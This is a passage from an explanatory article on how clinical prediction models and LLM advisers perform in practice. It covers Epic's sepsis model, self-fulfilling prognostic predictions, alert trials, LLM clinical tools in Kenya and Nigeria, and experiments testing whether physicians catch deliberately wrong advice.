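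Epic objected that several organizations had used the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patient outcomes, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. An alert that arrives after a doctor first suspects sepsis could still speed up treatment. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics any sooner when the hospital used the model.

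Even a model without leakage can be trained to predict an event that comes too late to guide treatment. Many developers of sepsis models label their data using Sepsis-3, a standard definition that combines suspected infection with organ dysfunction. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians reviewed vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that correctly predicts Sepsis-3 four hours ahead would therefore alert physicians about three hours after the clinicians' average recommended start time.

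### Different hospitals, years and definitions

The first version of the Epic model was also subject to dataset shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is applied to in practice. Epic developed it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

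*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it flagged 18% of all hospitalized patients. Only 183 of the septic patients it identified had not received antibiotics in time, so it rarely alerted doctors to a case they were treating too slowly.

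The new hospital and the later years may not account for the whole gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise. The two groups therefore tested the model against different outcomes. Scoring methods also vary. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations of the first version with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and the lowest matches the figure Kamran and colleagues obtained with their strictest cut-off.

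Scoring the same model in the same way at several hospitals is a fairer way to see how the hospital affects performance. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) did this with 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The first version of the model, running silently in the background, had AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

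By then, staff at these hospitals were receiving alerts from version 2, a different kind of model that Epic had released in 2022. Each of the four health systems had tuned it on its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version at every site. It also seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions, since its AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers counted only the scores before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

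Hospitals still needed different alert thresholds after local tuning. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Even with a suitable threshold at each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The model did worse at the two specialist centers, where more of the patients developed sepsis after leaving the emergency department, and those cases tend to be more complicated.

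The results for version 2 may somewhat overstate its performance. The model cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis definition before then. They made up 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory.

The alerts may also have influenced the outcome the researchers used to judge them. Under their version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as infected only if a clinician has ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a false alarm that prompts a doctor to order both can be recorded as a case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and that staff had already been receiving alerts from the first version, so this effect was probably small.

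By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations were still using the first version.

### Treatment that hides a risk

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a US project from the mid-1990s that examined whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The plan was to admit patients with a high predicted risk of death and treat the others at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But another system, which produced rules that people could read, had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

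The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of death described the records correctly. Doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home, removing the treatment that had made their risk look low.

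Confounding by indication made treatment look harmful in the sepsis dosing records, while effective treatment made asthma, a dangerous condition for pneumonia patients, look harmless in the pneumonia records. Testing the model on patients held out from training doesn't expose the error, because the held-out patients with asthma also went to intensive care. A model that rates them as low risk therefore scores better than one that correctly predicts they would be at high risk without treatment.

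The team decided the neural networks were too risky for a clinical trial. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error but could not inspect the networks for similar errors that nobody had thought of. The logistic regression model had also learned the asthma error, but the researchers could see its weight for asthma and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom had died. They trained a newer type of model that shows the effect of each factor as a graph. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the other methods they tried. It learned the asthma pattern again and also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. The model also gave a lower risk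 to patients with no recorded result for a common blood test of kidney function, probably because doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well, so a missing result leaks the doctors' judgement into the model.

Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) calls it a good model for health insurers in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, because insurers want to know how patients fare under the care they currently receive. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know how the patient would fare without that care. The asthma case was a near miss because the project never used the networks on patients. Nobody knows how many people the networks would have harmed.

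### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

Once doctors start acting on a model's predictions, their decisions can make a wrong prediction look right. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as certain to die. If doctors treat them all, 60 die and 40 survive, so the model is right about 60% of them. If doctors trust the model and withhold treatment, 95 die and 5 survive. The model's accuracy for these patients rises from 60% to 95% because 35 more of them die.

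A hospital that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the model was working better than before. The records would not reveal the mistake, because the 35 avoidable deaths look the same as the other 60. The records of those 60 are also less informative than before, since they no longer show that treatment would have failed. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and argues that both hinder learning. If the developers retrained the model on these 100 patients, it would assign such patients a higher probability of death.

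*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If the model puts stem-cell transplant recipients below that threshold, they no longer receive ECMO and their survival may get worse. ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to save some of them, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer gives them the treatment.

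van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out mathematically when this can happen. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it to choose treatments. They call it harmful if a group of patients then fares worse than before.

The main example is a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It uses a model to reserve the treatment for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumors respond better to it and they would benefit most. The survival gap between them and patients with slower-growing tumors widens, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart and raises the model's AUC.

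A rising AUC can also be a good sign. Its meaning depends on whom the hospital treated before and whom it treats now:

| Before the model | With the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated everyone | Treats only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Treated no one | Treats only low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Treated everyone | Treats only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
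| Treated no one | Treats only high-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. A successful early-warning system belongs in the last row because its AUC falls when staff prevent the emergencies it predicts. A hospital that judged the system by its AUC might then switch it off even though it was saving lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could put the Epic model's poor results in a new light. It is an unlikely explanation for the AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, though, because that study excluded stays in which the model could have triggered alerts, as Kamran and colleagues note.

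The other common measure of a model is calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk go on to have the event. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it cannot have improved anyone's outcome. Either doctors treated everyone as before, or they changed treatment only where it made no difference. A useful model should therefore become less well calibrated once doctors use it, which most hospitals would take as a reason to repair it.

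These proofs hold for a simple setting with two groups of patients, a treatment that previously went to everyone or to no one, and no other changes in the patient population. In most hospitals, doctors already treat some patients and not others, so staff can't read the answer directly from the table. The simulations show that harmful models can gain more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects, but they don't show how often this happens in practice.

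As a partial remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes that retraining give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced, and that models learn from patients whom doctors treated despite a predicted poor outcome. The second suggestion works only while some doctors continue to treat such patients.

### Accurate alerts that don't help

An alert can be correct and timely and still not help the patient. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of such alerts in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function, and doctors often overlook it because it causes no symptoms at first.

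The alert used a fixed rule, with no machine learning. It was triggered when a patient's creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or to 1.5 times its lowest level in the past week. The same rule defines acute kidney injury, so the alert was almost always correct. Laboratory errors made it wrong for only 11 of the 6,030 patients. For half of the patients, the alert popped up when a clinician opened the chart. For the others, the system recorded the alert without showing it.

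The pop-up alert changed clinicians' behavior only modestly. They ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, and added kidney injury to the problem list for 70.0% and 63.0%, respectively. Patients did not benefit overall. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a worse kidney injury (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). The death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

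At the two non-teaching hospitals, however, more of the 765 trial patients died in the alert group than under usual care. The alert group had 59 deaths (15.6%) and the usual-care group had 33 (8.6%), a relative risk of 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72). Adjusting for differences between the patients lowered the relative risk to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31). At the four teaching hospitals, the death rate was slightly lower with the alert, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

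It is unclear how reliable this finding is. The researchers had planned to compare the six hospitals but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results, which makes a chance finding more likely. But the usual-care death rate of 8.6% matched the rate at the same hospitals two years before the trial, so the gap probably isn't explained by unusually few deaths in the comparison group.

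The researchers also looked for a cause of the deaths and didn't find one. Extra fluids, changes in medication, kidney consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain them. Wilson and colleagues speculate that the alert may have distracted staff from more important care, or led them to do something unnecessary for fear of legal trouble. They regard the link with non-teaching hospitals as a hypothesis for further research.

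The alert told doctors about the injury but gave no advice specific to the patient. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested a kidney alert that also recommended a set of measures in 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed and treated more of the injuries, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve. A meta-analysis by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, found slightly more favorable results. Across 13 studies with 41,837 patients, alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and more dialysis, but not with fewer deaths.

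Ethics boards classed the Yale trial as minimal risk and waived patients' consent, partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. Wilson and colleagues concluded that this assumption was wrong.

### What better offline tests can find

Leakage is the easiest of these faults to find in past records, because doctors' orders are time-stamped. Developers can repeat the calculation of Kamran and colleagues on data they already have, or leave the orders out of the model's inputs. The calculation is an imperfect check, since an order is only a rough sign of suspicion and the records don't show which patients the doctors would have missed without help.

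Hospitals can also detect dataset shift before launch by testing the model on their own recent patients, ideally in a silent trial. A good result at another hospital is weak evidence that the model will work at theirs, as the thresholds of 14 and 37 for the same product show.

To find a risk that past treatment has hidden, someone with clinical knowledge has to look inside the model and notice an implausible pattern. A better accuracy score is not enough. This inspection worked for asthma because doctors know that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia, but a less surprising error could go unnoticed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict a patient's risk separately with and without a given treatment. Physicians need that comparison to choose a treatment, but models trained on ordinary records are subject to the same confounding by indication as treatment recommenders.

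Developers can partly foresee a self-fulfilling prediction. Before launch, they can list which patients would gain or lose treatment under the model and check whether earlier trials found that the treatment helps those patients. In the radiotherapy example, this check would have been enough to stop the plan. But the amount of harm depends on how often doctors follow the model, which developers cannot learn from records made before launch. To measure the harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which researchers give randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is less reliable because other aspects of care change over the same period.

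The kidney alert identified nearly every patient correctly, so a test on past records would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Any harm came from how staff responded to the alert. A silent trial, in which staff don't see the alerts, would also have missed that harm. The usual-care group in the Yale trial was in effect a silent trial.

Some of these checks also become harder once a model is in routine use. Wong and colleagues considered it ideal to run both versions of the Epic model silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

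## What happens to care when clinicians see the advice?

Researchers can study clinicians' responses to a system's advice offline by asking them to judge advice about past patients. But clinicians may choose differently when their choice decides a patient's treatment.

### Choosing a plan that a patient will receive

Before radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a specialist plans how to deliver enough radiation to the tumor while sparing the healthy organs around it. At the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, Chris McIntosh, Tom Purdie and colleagues built software that drafts these plans by finding the most similar patients among 99 earlier cases. A 2021 press release from the center's parent network, UHN, titled *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*, describes how they tested the software in two phases.

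In the first phase, oncologists compared the software's plan with a human-made one for 50 patients who had already been treated. In the second phase, they made the same comparison for 50 patients about to start treatment, and each patient received the chosen plan. The criteria were the same, the two groups of patients were similar, and the researchers did not reveal which plan was which. The oncologists chose the software's plan 83% of the time for past patients and 61% of the time for current ones.

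The software's plans had not become much worse. Oncologists rated 92% of them clinically acceptable in the first phase and 86% in the second, according to Ridley in *Will physicians trust radiation therapy planned by AI?*. The researchers concluded that the drop came mainly from a change in how the treating physicians perceived the software. The plans were unlabeled, but an oncologist could still guess which one came from the software. In *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?*, Bassett (2021) reports that the researchers attributed oncologists' choices of the inferior plan to where the oncologists thought it came from. Borfitz (2021), in *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine*, quotes Purdie as saying that when the two plans were about equally good, physicians seemed to go back to the kind they had used before.

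This explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from few oncologists. Two of the nine in the second phase accounted for most of the preference for human plans. Seven oncologists judged the first phase, so the drop may partly reflect a change in who was choosing. The number of patients was also small, so the true drop could be anywhere from about 5 to 39 percentage points if each patient counts as one independent comparison.

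It is also unclear whether patients were worse off, because the study compared choices of plan, not cures or side effects. The oncologists chose the plan that complied better with clinical guidelines in 85% of past cases and 72% of current ones, which suggests that responsibility for a real patient made their choices worse. But Neha Vapiwala, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania who was not involved in the study, told Bassett that even when a plan looks perfect by the guidelines, a doctor can remember how similar patients fared.

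The hospital now uses the software for most of its prostate cancer patients. Building it took about six months, and getting everyone comfortable with it took more than two years, so the 61% figure may describe only early use.

### Better notes in Kenya

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, uses an LLM tool called AI Consult. The clinics rely on clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma. As an officer fills in a patient's record, the tool automatically checks the entry and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice on diagnosis and treatment. The officer is free to ignore the advice.

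In 2025, Penda and its research partners compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the tool and others didn't. Independent physicians rated visits from the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. All the clinicians who had used the tool and answered a survey said it had improved their care.

Rated errors are a surrogate outcome and do not directly measure whether patients recover better. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes in a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group they were in. Treatment failure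 meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six family physicians decided which cases qualified.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, 2.2%) than without it (94 of 4,654, 2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), where a ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool.

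The likely reason is that the two groups' patients came from different clinics. Because the researchers randomized officers and not patients, the number of patients in each group varied widely from clinic to clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, then the raw totals partly compare clinics. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

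| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,250 (2.6%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. The trial's adjusted analysis gives each clinic and each officer a separate baseline, which accounts for this and keeps one officer with many patients and many failures from dominating the result.

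The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it doesn't prove a benefit. Estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the common average, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each clinic had been estimated separately. About twice as many patients were lost to follow-up in the group with the tool as in the other group (61 against 29), which could affect the result because each group had only about 100 failures.

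The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large increase is unlikely and a modest benefit is possible. The trial provided much less information about severe harm. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and the confidence interval ran from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. Detecting a modest difference in such rare events would require more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe in their summary, but the data fit better with their warning that finding no difference is not evidence of equal safety.

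In a review of 2,000 visits, the notes again improved. Officers with the tool were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). But the trial found no clear difference in whether feverish patients received the right antibiotics, or in how often officers diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Part of the improvement may have been in the writing, because officers could copy the tool's suggestions straight into the record. When they did, the physicians grading the notes were partly grading text from the LLM.

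Care could also have improved in ways that are hard to detect within two weeks. Most of the patients had infections or other common complaints, and 98% of those treated without the tool had no treatment failure. Better control of blood pressure would prevent strokes only years later.

### Good advice that clinicians didn't use

The trial's panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, which marks the most serious concerns. It rated 918 (92%) safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 42 (4%) unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232 (23%). The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (72%).

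Overrides can't explain most of those unjustified responses. Even if all 232 overrides were unjustified, the other 484 unjustified responses came from officers who followed at least part of the advice. If every case of full compliance was also unjustified, that still leaves 289 among the 573 officers who followed only some of the advice. Since nearly all the advice was sound, these officers' usual mistake was probably to leave out something the patient needed.

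Officers in these clinics disregarded good advice more often than bad advice, although the safety argument for decision support relies on physicians rejecting bad advice. A newer model would not necessarily solve this problem. The trial used GPT-4o, which is now well behind the best systems, but officers already left much of its good advice unused.

Some officers may have had good reasons that they didn't write down, such as a patient who could not afford a test. Also, 42 unsafe recommendations are too few to show how reliably officers catch bad ones. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites another study of an LLM adviser, at 16 Kenyan clinics. In that study, the adviser gave harmful advice in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients.

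### Reviewers who had met the patient

A study in Nigeria tested directly whether reading notes is a good way to judge an adviser. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, worked with community health workers at two clinics in Kano. For each of 660 visits, a health worker examined the patient and wrote a care plan, received feedback from an LLM, and then wrote a revised plan. A physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment, so neither of the health worker's plans affected anyone. By the next day, the same physician had rated both plans without being told which was which. (For these ratings, the researchers used only the visits after they had fixed an error in the blinding.)

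After seeing the LLM's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians found at least one error in 64.2% of the original plans, and the feedback lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. After the feedback, there were slightly fewer missing drugs and instructions, but more tests of no clinical use.

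Three academic physicians who had never met the patients reviewed the notes for 59 of them. The researchers chose these cases because the on-site physician saw either serious potential harm in the original plan or a large change after the feedback. The table compares the two groups of reviewers on these cases.

| Problem in the plan | Academic reviewers: original rate | Change after feedback | On-site physicians: original rate | Change after feedback |
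|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 63.4% | −15.8 points | 93.2% | −3.6 points |
| Risk of short-term harm | 50.0% | −12.5 points | 90.5% | −5.0 points |
| Risk of long-term harm | 20.1% | −8.4 points | 47.1% | −6.5 points |

All three improvements were statistically significant for the academic reviewers, but none was for the on-site physicians. With only 59 patients, the gap between the reviewers and the physicians is uncertain, and it is small for long-term harm. The near-zero change across the full set of blinded ratings is stronger evidence against a large benefit.

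Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the LLM recommended more care. The academic reviewers, who were more highly trained, valued this and may have understood the long-term risks better. But the on-site physicians had talked to the patients and may have doubted that they would keep up more aggressive treatment. The study can't show which group was right.

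Laboratory tests gave a more objective answer for three conditions. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the feedback, health workers ordered 27 more anemia tests, and one (3.7%) was positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested broadly, so the LLM was poor at choosing whom to test. The 15 extra tests for urinary infection also found one case. The feedback led health workers to drop 30 unnecessary malaria tests, along with one that would have been positive. In that case, the LLM's feedback had been to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the drug.

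That case was unusual, but the health workers were generally poor at telling good advice from bad. The LLM suggested 3.8 changes per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Health workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that brought the plan closer and 34% of those that moved it away. They had been trained to treat the feedback as possibly wrong and to accept only what they agreed with.

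Poor information explains some of the bad advice. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the physicians' descriptions of symptoms instead of the health workers', its suggestions about tests improved, but it still suggested more than one change per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. These comparisons assume the physician's plan is correct, which it sometimes won't be, and use a second LLM to classify the suggestions.

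The health workers also knew that nobody would act on their plans, so a bad choice would have no consequences. In 77% of cases, they would normally have referred the patient to a physician. As in the first phase of the Toronto study, they might have been more selective if the patient had received the plan.

### Alerts that bring a team to the bedside

Deaths have fallen after some live systems were introduced. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital network in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates a patient's risk of getting seriously worse every 15 minutes. When the score reaches the highest-risk range, the software alerts the rapid response team, critical-care staff who go to patients on ordinary wards. Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool* describes how the network checked how often the alerts fired and for whom before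 choosing to send them to this team instead of the patient's main doctor or nurse. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the software holds back an alert if the patient is already receiving intensive or comfort care, or has triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert within the past six hours.

Thomas Nahass and colleagues evaluated the program in 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the share of these patients who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the launch. The response team attended 37.5% of their hospital stays, up from 25.3%, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

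This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed to the fall in deaths. The odds of death fell by 24% in the raw figures and by 18% after adjusting for the patients' risk, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill. The hospitals had also trained staff and changed their procedures. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, attributed the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

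*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), a study of the same index in 9,938 patients at one academic center, used a design that deals better with this problem. The design, called regression discontinuity, compares patients whose scores were just high enough to trigger an alert with patients whose scores were just too low. The two groups should be about equally ill, so a sudden difference at the threshold is probably an effect of the alert and the response to it. The intervention was associated with a drop of 10.4 percentage points in a combined outcome of rapid response team calls, transfers to intensive care and cardiac arrests.

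That result applies only to patients near the threshold, and the combined outcome is hard to interpret. This study counted a call to the response team as a bad event, whereas the New Jersey alert was meant to increase calls. According to the study's abstract, its alerts started a joint routine for ward nurses and physicians. A drop in the combined outcome could mean that patients had fewer emergencies, or that ward staff dealt with more of them without calling the team.

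Of these alert studies, the one with the strongest design is a randomized trial of an early-warning system based on nurses' records. NEJM Journal Watch reports that it covered 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the other units, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in units with the system also had shorter stays, but they were about 25% more likely to need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. The extra transfers may have contributed to the benefit if they got patients into intensive care in time.

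This system detects nurses' concern from patterns in how closely they watch a patient. The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model mostly reflected what clinicians already suspected, but one person's suspicion can still be new information to a colleague. A nurse who keeps rechecking a patient's vital signs may be worried well before the doctor is, and the system makes that worry visible to the whole team.

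### Sepsis alerts in the NHS

The New Jersey figures are less convincing because similar falls in England's National Health Service (NHS) often did not hold up under closer analysis. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) examined deaths at four trusts, organizations that each run one or more hospitals. Their sepsis alerts used simple rules based on vital signs, with no machine learning. In all four trusts, fewer patients with serious infections died after the alerts were introduced.

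Death rates may already have been falling, so the researchers used an interrupted time series. They estimated the trend before the launch, projected it forward and checked whether deaths dropped below it. They also adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses and time of admission. After these adjustments, only one trust still had a statistically significant fall in deaths linked to the alert.

Even in an interrupted time series, the effect of another change made at the same time can be mistaken for an effect of the alert. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis on patients with bleeding in the upper digestive tract, whom a sepsis alert should not affect. If deaths among these patients had also fallen when the alert was launched, the cause would probably have been something other than the alert. Random assignment would have ruled out other causes more reliably, but the trusts had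 generally introduced their alerts everywhere at once.

In two trusts, deaths fell more among older patients than among younger ones, a difference the average result does not show. Staff told the researchers that alerts worked better on general wards than in intensive care. They also said alerts worked better when an emergency outreach team was available around the clock and when staff were not receiving several other alerts. The study did not test these impressions separately.

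### Why some tools changed outcomes and others only changed notes

One likely reason is that the New Jersey alert brought in people with critical-care skills who would otherwise have been elsewhere. AI Consult and the Nigerian adviser returned their suggestions to the clinician who had already seen the patient, and who had the same training and equipment as before. An accurate message may do little by itself, as the kidney-injury alert trial showed.

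The number of bad outcomes a tool can prevent also depends on how common they are among its patients. Among high-risk patients in New Jersey, about 230 in 1,000 died before the launch, and an 18% reduction in the odds prevents about 33 of those deaths. In the Kenyan trial, about 20 patients in 1,000 had a treatment failure without the tool. The trial's best estimate was a larger reduction in the odds, 23%, but this prevents only about five failures per 1,000. The Kenyan tool may therefore appear not to have helped mainly because few patients were at risk and the trial was too small. The nursing-record trial detected a difference of only four deaths per 1,000 because it was about six times as large as the Kenyan trial.

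Some surrogate measures, such as the quality of clinical notes, can also improve without any change in the patient's treatment. A note improves as soon as a clinician copies text from an LLM that writes well. Laboratory results and death rates are much harder to improve this way. The Nigerian study found a benefit mainly where reviewers had only the notes.

None of this proves that response teams make alerts work. The studies differed in their patients, countries, tools and methods, and except for the nursing-record trial, the best results came from studies without random assignment. The evidence is also more about alerts than treatment advice. A dose recommender such as the AI Clinician is closer to AI Consult, because its advice goes to the physician already treating the patient. To find out how much the response team matters, hospitals could randomly assign units to send the same score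 to either the ward doctor or the team.

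## How often do physicians catch wrong advice?

In ordinary care, as in the Kenyan trial, unsafe advice is usually too rare for researchers to measure how reliably clinicians catch it. They have therefore deliberately given physicians wrong advice about invented or past cases. Physicians rejected most of the wrong advice in some experiments but followed about half of it or more in others.

### Extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit

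The best result comes from the London sepsis simulation described earlier. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians on six patients each (228 trials), giving them safe advice for four patients and unsafe advice for two. The researchers wrote all the recommendations but told the physicians that they came from an AI system that had done well on past records. In one case, the unsafe advice was to raise the vasopressor dose sharply in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

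The physicians assessed each patient and chose doses, then saw the advice and chose again. Finally, the researchers asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones (21% to 37%). Some who didn't stop an unsafe recommendation had asked for a senior colleague's opinion, and counting these requests as catches raises the share of unsafe recommendations caught to 92%. A senior colleague would probably have rejected such extreme advice, but the experiment didn't test this.

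A physician can reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. After seeing the advice, physicians changed their own prescription in 46% of trials. Their vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The physicians most influenced by the unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion. In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, an experimenter playing the nurse tried three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

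Physicians would probably catch less unsafe advice on a real ward. In the study, they had already chosen a dose, so a dangerous recommendation stood out against their own, and they had no time limit. Festor and colleagues also chose extreme unsafe doses, because it is hard to prove that a moderate dose would harm a particular sepsis patient, and they warn that this may have inflated the stop rate. Unsafe advice appeared in a third of the trials, so a physician who had just seen one extreme dose had good reason to look out for another. If only one recommendation in a hundred were unsafe, a physician might go weeks without seeing one.

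### Why physicians miss other errors

A 2025 Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, used errors that were harder to spot. Its 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones a trained doctor should be able to identify.

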